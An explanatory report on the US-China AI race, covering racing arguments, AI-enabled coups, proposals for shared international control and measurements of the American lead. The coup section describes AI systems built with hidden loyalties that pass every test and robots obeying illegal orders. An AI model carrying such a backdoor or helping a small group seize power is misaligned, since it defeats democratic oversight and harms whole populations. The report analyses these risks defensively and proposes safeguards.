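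Rendall and colleagues consider Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship reasonable, and such a dictatorship would also change the result. If it is as bad as a catastrophe, racing is worthwhile in all three cases in the table, though only barely when racing does little to stop the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

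Katzke and Futerman argue that even a government concerned only with its own survival should prefer that neither country races, so their argument does not depend on Compton's view. They agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided that the United States stayed democratic. They doubt that it would, because the few people in control of a superintelligence could also overpower their own country.

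Supporters of racing need to believe that winning would bring a lasting advantage, that China would pursue it even if the United States held back, and that a Chinese victory would be bad enough to justify the added danger of racing. Opponents can accept that winning would be decisive, as Katzke and Futerman do, but they need to believe that racing adds substantially to the danger and that China would respond to American restraint.

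Sharing safety research requires less agreement about China's intentions. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A reliable alignment method could likewise reduce the danger even if both countries kept racing. Governments might still hesitate to share one, because an AI system that does what its makers want is also more useful to an army.

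## The case that no single country's lead is safe

Katzke and Futerman doubted that the United States would stay democratic if a few people there controlled a superintelligence. Other researchers start from that doubt and agree with Aschenbrenner that a dictatorship with powerful AI could be permanent, but they think a democracy far ahead of other countries in AI might become a dictatorship too.

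On this view, comparing countries or blocs is a mistake, because the danger depends on who could stop the president, general or chief executive who would give a superintelligence its orders. A single score for "US-EU" leadership, like the one in the 2022 survey, leaves this out. An American superintelligence might be outside most Americans' control, and Europeans could have even less say over it.

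### How AI could remove the checks inside a democracy

Aschenbrenner feared that dictators would no longer need human enforcers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends this concern to established democracies, which also depend on people who can refuse orders. In 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. With AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, a small group, or even one person, could seize power without the cooperation of officials or soldiers. The heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers would be best placed to try.

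The AI might be openly loyal to one person. Suppose a government rushes robot soldiers into service during a crisis. Their makers have trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. A president could similarly replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential instructions first.

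The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually an army might buy drones that passed every test and still answered to the company's head. This would be very hard today, because it would take a lot of technical work and employees would probably notice. It would be much easier once AI did most of the company's research.

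Even if armies use no AI, a few people might keep the strongest systems for themselves. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. That is roughly the difference between GPT-2, an early text generator, and ChatGPT. A group with this advantage could use it to plan election campaigns, find gaps in the constitution or hack into the army's machines.

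All three dangers appear in one of the paper's stories. In 2030 the US government merges frontier development into a single project for national security reasons. The project's director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon will do with the technology, so he has them build a secret loyalty to himself into every later system, and no outside organisation is advanced enough to find it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the army's robots surround the White House.

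Davidson and colleagues think AI could help someone take over an autocracy as well as a democracy. Solving alignment would not remove the danger. A long national lead could make the consequences much worse, because the leaders of a coup in the leading country, currently the United States, could go on to dominate the rest of the world.

The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's, and the first two dangers also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and coups have been rare in mature democracies. But some elected leaders have weakened democracy step by step, as in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. AI could help such leaders before anyone has a robot army, because cheap AI labour would let a government watch many more opponents and prosecute them selectively.

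### One Western project or several

Some Americans, including members of a congressional commission, have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could put all American frontier development under one authority. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project with several competing ones in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

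A merger would end the race between Western companies. The gain might be small, because regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes gives companies a reason to publish safety research or expose one another's faults. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could extend the American lead and allow more time for a later pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the model or blockade Taiwan. American officials who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to stop at the critical moment.

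A single project could make security better or worse. The government would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them, but the project would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill to examine its models and expose a secret loyalty. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the gap in capabilities between it and everyone else would grow. It would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could.

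Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Their answer depends partly on how likely they think misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10 per cent, which they acknowledge is lower than many other people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 per cent might accept a more powerful government in exchange for a slower, more careful project.

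They also think that how well a government designs either arrangement matters more than which one it chooses. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt them and sell access. If several companies remained, the government could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. However, a government can repeal such rules more easily than it can get rid of several real competitors.

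### Safeguards for a democratic leader

A democracy's lead is meaningfully democratic only if elected representatives and courts can restrain the people who command the AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that nobody, including the head of state, should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through many human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or large operations could need approval from several people, with a possible court veto. Armies should also buy from several suppliers that use different developers' AI, because a secret loyalty in one company's model could affect every robot maker that relied on it.

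Inside AI companies, models should refuse to help anyone, including the chief executive, evade security or build a secret loyalty into a model. Outside auditors would need to see the training data. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with the training data found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team without the data did not. Legislators from all the main parties should know what the strongest systems can do. If a capability is too dangerous to publish, the government should still share it with several independent bodies, so that the president's staff are not the only people who have it.

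A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot change the terms of an AI company's contract on its own, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The contract looks like weak protection if the company needs the government's permission to operate. The second reply is stronger, because safeguards can deter people who have not yet decided to break the law.

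Foreign governments could be a further check. In the Second World War, the Quebec Agreement set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons, and Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. An ally could threaten to withdraw something the project needed, but only if the leading country could not easily replace it.

### What the other countries have

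According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), countries without frontier developers are vulnerable if they adopt American or Chinese AI, because the supplier can cut them off, copy their data or hold back its best models. If they avoid it, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

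In June 2026, an American order against Anthropic's foreign users showed how quickly access can end. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended its two newest models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Europe has machines and customers that AI companies need. Besides Dutch lithography machines, it supplies optics and other chipmaking equipment, and EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Europe is much weaker in AI itself. RAND, a research institute, estimates that European models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft as an investor and customer.

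EU officials say they want AI sovereignty, meaning more control over the AI that Europe uses. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven large data centres, known as gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. The first should open around mid-2028. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) want the Commission's president to order an urgent report on how Europe should prepare for AGI. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

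Japan's strengths are robots, precision engineering and decades of data from its factories. Noetra, a new developer backed by a government agency and 44 investors, is building models for machines that work in factories, hospitals and transport. It aims to finish a general model around 2028 and one for robots around 2030, using about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The US government could therefore interrupt Japan's most important AI project by restricting chip exports.

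South Korea is a leading maker of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also comes closest to having a broad group of model developers. Its science ministry, citing the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts eight from South Korea in 2025, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones, but the government is funding several groups of companies that are competing to build better ones.

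Taiwan has chip factories but no frontier developer. The factories are important to both superpowers, which gives Taiwan influence but also makes it a target. India has researchers and a very large market, and Brookings lists it among countries that might later join a coalition led by Europe, Japan and South Korea. K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to India's government, co-wrote the blueprint, though that does not make it Indian policy.

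The Gulf states have capital to invest and are building large data centres, including one in Abu Dhabi for the American-led Stargate project. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries trying to build "sovereign AI" as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. The Emirates still need American chips, so G42 had to sell its Chinese holdings.

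The 2022 survey's regions obscure much of the dependence between countries. Japan and the United Arab Emirates are in different regions, but both depend on chips that the US government can cut off.

### Proposals for shared control

In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, argued at Davos that democratic "middle powers" could work together as the world order broke down. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (Emerson, 2026) argues that this will succeed only if the EU plays a major part. Three proposals show what such cooperation might mean for AI, and they differ most in how they treat the United States.

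| Proposal | Members | Control | Effect on others' racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, joint frontier project | Countries with talent, data and chips but too small to stay at the frontier alone | Governments oversee managers, who run the project day to day | No ban; better conditions might attract researchers to safer work |
| Brookings, coalition for industrial AI | Europe, Japan and South Korea first; others later | Large spending needs a supermajority; members get access in return for contributions | No ban; members can still work with American and Chinese companies |
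| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | The US and eight allies; others by invitation | The US has 52 per cent of votes, with extra rules for major decisions | Members ban outside frontier training; other countries that stop get trade and other benefits |

Abecassis and colleagues want the member countries of their proposed project to build frontier models together, as European countries pooled their aircraft industries in Airbus. They say that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to California, so it counts researchers the project might recruit, not those it already has.

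Brookings recommends developing AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and defence rather than competing with American chatbots. Buyers in these sectors may care more about which country's law binds the supplier than about price. Under the proposal, governments would promise in advance to buy the results.

Forethought's plan is the most ambitious. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

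Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for such a project. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would hire existing companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought hopes that a monopoly would then let the members slow down at dangerous moments.

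With 52 per cent of the shares, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, so if every share carried a vote, they and the United States would have 67 per cent, barely enough. But the plan also reserves 23 per cent for later investors, including companies, which would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or about 68 per cent, unless the treaty capped its votes. It could then reach two-thirds of the votes alone, and the only check on it would be the need for two-thirds of the founders to agree.

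Every founding government could switch off the project's data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures are meant to stop an American government from taking over the project once it has AGI. But half the data centres would be in the United States, so the switches would have to work even after American soldiers had entered the buildings.

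Despite its importance, Taiwan would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join. China would not be a founder either, because the United States would probably refuse to include it. China would have to choose between joining later on American terms, giving up frontier training in return for benefits, and losing all AI-related trade with the members. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a rival that expects to lose applies here too. A Chinese government that saw the project as American domination backed by allies might try to sabotage it.

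### Speed, security and free-riding

International projects tend to be slow. Noetra and the gigafactories will take until at least 2028, while Negele and colleagues think AGI could arrive by 2030. Brookings compares Airbus, which had its own budget and firm orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Forethought also warns that bureaucracy could let a competitor overtake an international project, or lead to mistakes that allow AI to take over.

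Money is a related problem. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though they warn that the figures are unreliable. Europe's gigafactory programme could pay for one such cluster, but it will split the money among up to seven sites. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

Sharing control also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. Splitting the weights among governments would help protect them in storage, but researchers still have to use the model to improve it. A project with many members would need to trust staff from all of them, and a strict rule against hiring foreigners would defeat much of the project's purpose.

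Free-riding may be the hardest problem for the middle powers' projects. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and close to the frontier, so a government can let others pay for development and use the results. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most uses in factories, hospitals and shipping. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments will probably stop companies from publishing models that could help to make weapons, which would leave free-riders further behind. Brookings proposes giving shared computing power only to members that keep contributing. This would solve the problem inside the coalition, but it would give outsiders no reason to join if free models remain good enough.

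Another frontier developer could also make the race worse. Abecassis and colleagues expect their project to compete on trustworthiness, and it might, but its members would face the same pressure to keep up as everyone else, with less money. Of the three proposals, only Forethought's directly restricts frontier training elsewhere, and it does so by giving the United States most of the power feared in the coup argument.

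### China's proposal

China's government also says that no single country should control AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), open to any willing government. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the agreement supports the purposes of the UN Charter, promises "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity.

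Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports a speech in which China's president, Xi Jinping, called the AI cooperation organisation a response to the Global South. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. In this account, the main danger of concentrated AI is that poorer countries will miss its benefits and have no voice in its rules. American writers on coups worry more about what whoever leads in AI could do with that power.

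WAICO has a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua's reports mention no inspections of AI companies and no limits on training. On that evidence, WAICO could give other countries more access to Chinese AI, but it would not let them stop a Chinese developer or government that had gained a large lead.

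The American reaction could affect other coalitions too. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains that also includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The draft does not name China, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington adopted that rule and read it broadly, the EU, Japan and South Korea might have to leave Pax Silica to build their own AI coalition.

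## How large the American lead is and what it rests on

By most 2026 measurements, the best Chinese models trail the best publicly available American ones by three to seven months. Anthropic describes two possible futures for 2028, one in which China trails by one to two years and a second in which it trails by a few months. The measured gap is close to the second. The American lead comes mainly from computing power. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by using foreign chips and learning from American models, but both became harder in late 2026.

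### How a score becomes a number of months

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. The 18-point gap could represent a few weeks of progress or a year, depending on how fast scores have been rising.

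Analysts convert a score into a time lag by looking up when an American model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with an earlier version of the same index. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the lag by this method, although Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

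This is a backward-looking gap. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's best American model. Estimates of the forward-looking gap depend on guesses about chips and talent, and the gap could be much longer after a sudden American advance.

Epoch AI has repeated the backward-looking calculation for every day since 2023, using its own index. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

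Small differences in score can change the measured gap considerably. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored about 145.3, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April. Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal, so o3 counted as ahead and the gap was about eight and a half months. If Qwen3-Max had scored half a point more, it would have counted as o3's equal, and the gap would probably have been measured from xAI's Grok 4 in July, making it less than six months. The scores are not precise enough to reliably distinguish models half a point apart. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, and the top of that range would have put it about level with the best American models.

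### Why the estimates differ

Several other groups have measured the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute tested two for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a similar result because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. These include Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) and the cybersecurity estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index, according to HeadTopics'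 *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | General ability, US and China | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General ability, closed and open-weight | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
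| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks, closed and open-weight | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 |

Raschka's figure is the smallest partly because Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro only a month earlier. That model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before it. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because it increases daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka also uses one fixed version of the index, on which Kimi scores 337 and Fable 5.2 scores 368. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its current index, and Chinese models do slightly worse on the new ones, including one that checks how often a model makes things up. This may partly explain why 47 against 65 looks so much worse than 337 against 368.

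The measured lead also varies with the length of the task. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns that Chinese models' past progress in catching up does not show whether they will soon match the large jump that American models made in April 2026.

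Public tests can make a model look better than it is, either because every good model now gets nearly full marks or because the questions have leaked into training data. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 61. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on that private test it was well behind the older Opus 4.6. American companies also present their models favourably. SPAR, a research programme, found that developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

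All these estimates date models from their public release, which probably makes the American lead look too small. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in August, the releases are four months apart even though the American company was seven months ahead. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that this happens regularly, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models back for months while Chinese developers rush theirs out. The analysis therefore adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate that outsiders cannot check without knowing what each company has finished but not released.

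### The 13-month estimate

The Institute for Progress has estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. ChinaTalk explains that the estimate starts from the computing power of the leading American developers, which is about 16 times that of Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5, which is close to the measured gap.

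The numbers fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

Lead = 3.25 × log₂(16) = 13 months

By the same rule, the 6.5 months from distillation are equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes the effect in the same way. The remaining fourfold disadvantage accounts for the other 6.5 months.

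An error in the ratio of 16 would change the answer only moderately. If the true ratio were 8, the lead would be about 10 months, and if it were 32, about 16 months. But other counts are much lower. The national shares of computing power given by Abecassis and colleagues imply a ratio of only five. The rule would then give a lead of about 7.5 months, leaving very little for distillation to explain. Comparing leading developers is probably better, because no single developer can use all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* made this point in 2025, when it forecast that a fivefold national advantage would produce a lead of only three to six months.

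The estimate's weakest assumption is that small experiments show how much distillation helps a frontier model. ChinaTalk describes the evidence as scarce and mentions experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. DeepSeek owned both models, so it could see all of the stronger one's reasoning, and the weaker one had a lot of room to improve. A Chinese developer that copies Claude starts with a much better model, may see only part of Claude's reasoning, and wants its own model to do long tasks, not just mathematics.

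Distillation may also matter less than other ways of following a leader. Developers now get many of their largest gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for successful attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), written by a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says that copied answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest improvements. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that Chinese developers can buy training environments (the practice tasks for this learning) some time after American companies do, at a steep discount. If such shortcuts are worth several months, either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or chips alone would give the United States a lead of more than 13 months.

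The coming year will be a better test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It now hides more of its models' reasoning and detects copying better, and says early evidence suggests distillers are getting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. If the institute is right and these defences hold, the gap should grow towards 13 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months.

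The defences may not hold. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers give Chinese users access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell the users' conversations as training data. A company also cannot easily hide what its model does on a customer's own computer, such as editing files and running tests, so Chinese developers can still learn from the model's programming work.

### Where China gets its chips

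The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China cannot buy the Dutch machines needed for the best chips. It also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which American rules have barred it from buying since December 2024. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

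If Chinese developers had to rely on domestic chips, the rule of 3.25 months per doubling would put them about 18 months behind before any distillation. Foreign chips may therefore shorten their lag by about five months, nearly as much as the institute credits to distillation. This estimate is rough because one year's chip production differs from the total stock in use.

Chinese companies get foreign chips in several ways:

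- They can buy some legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally for gaming and design, that fall just below the limits in the export rules.
- Others reach China through smugglers. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, in some cases after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand.
- Renting is the largest channel. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore, but ByteDance also uses a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle.

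The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports that China's embassy called this claim and the accompanying accusation of distillation entirely unfounded.

Enforcement can close some of these channels. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres may have a larger effect, because it applies to renting. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed its next models because it has fewer advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to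 separate the effect of this rule from that of the new defences against distillation.

DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

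A country short of chips can still produce a good model. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, argued in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that export controls affect an entire AI industry more than any single training run. A company can put most of its chips into one model and still have too few for experiments or for serving customers. A competitive model from DeepSeek or Moonshot is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

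Limited capital, especially for startups, contributes to the shortage alongside export controls, according to Chan's testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have bought fewer chips than American developers.

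### Talent, electricity and data

Many Americans believe China has other strengths that will let it catch up. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, argues that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to rival American ones. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks all three are poor evidence that China is catching up at the frontier.

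Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian, who cites the figure in response to concerns about well-known researchers returning to China. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. The retention figure covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it misses those who never leave China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that more of them are staying to work there. That could matter over a decade, but Qian is concerned with the much shorter period in which the United States might slow AI development.

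China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker objection because a data centre needs spare power in one place, whatever the country's population. Her main point is that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, and would be a larger advantage if Huawei could make many more of them.

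American and Chinese developers begin training on much the same, mostly Western, web text, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outside companies from collecting what their users write. Both groups now rely less on such text. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training, which use specialised data and practice tasks, will take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. China's industry for producing that specialised data is still young.

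Qian's argument concerns the resources behind AI progress, but several reports of a closing gap rely on the models' results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, in a ranking by the testing company Arena. According to CFR's account, a later American and British government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity. Both results can be right, because a model's ability can vary widely between kinds of programming.

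Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. Heffernan gives the scores from March 2026 that produced a gap of 2.7 per cent. On Arena's general ranking, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers and calculates the ratings from their choices, much as chess ratings come from games. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time:

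1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The 2.7 per cent has little meaning, because the ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing any model's abilities. The 56 per cent shows that users often like Chinese models nearly as much as American ones. But many users ask questions that several models can answer well, so it is weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, which matter most for safety.

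The evidence from cybersecurity is harder to dismiss. AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in November 2026 the testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73 per cent. In the harder of the two scenarios, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 or $3, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more tries. Vals used only two scenarios, and Epoch AI's estimate of the gap a month earlier was still six to seven months. But a country that is months behind on average can already have models good enough to do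 serious harm.

### Whether China is racing for the same thing

The size of the lead matters most if the United States and China both want to be first to build AGI or superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that a shortage of resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects to gain more by using AI widely and building it into machines and factories.

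Chinese policy documents mostly support this view. In his testimony, Chan cited the 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative as examples of Beijing's focus on using AI in industry and public services. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. China can therefore pursue both adoption and military power, and neither necessarily requires the world's best model.

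The Chinese government's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of its priorities and expectations than its plans are, because it had to give something up. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to be first would probably have let them buy the chips. The decision makes more sense if the government cares most about industrial independence or expects a much longer contest.

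Chinese developers are more ambitious at the frontier than these policies suggest, and several of their leaders have said they want to build AGI. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that "China will forever be a follower" without more original work.

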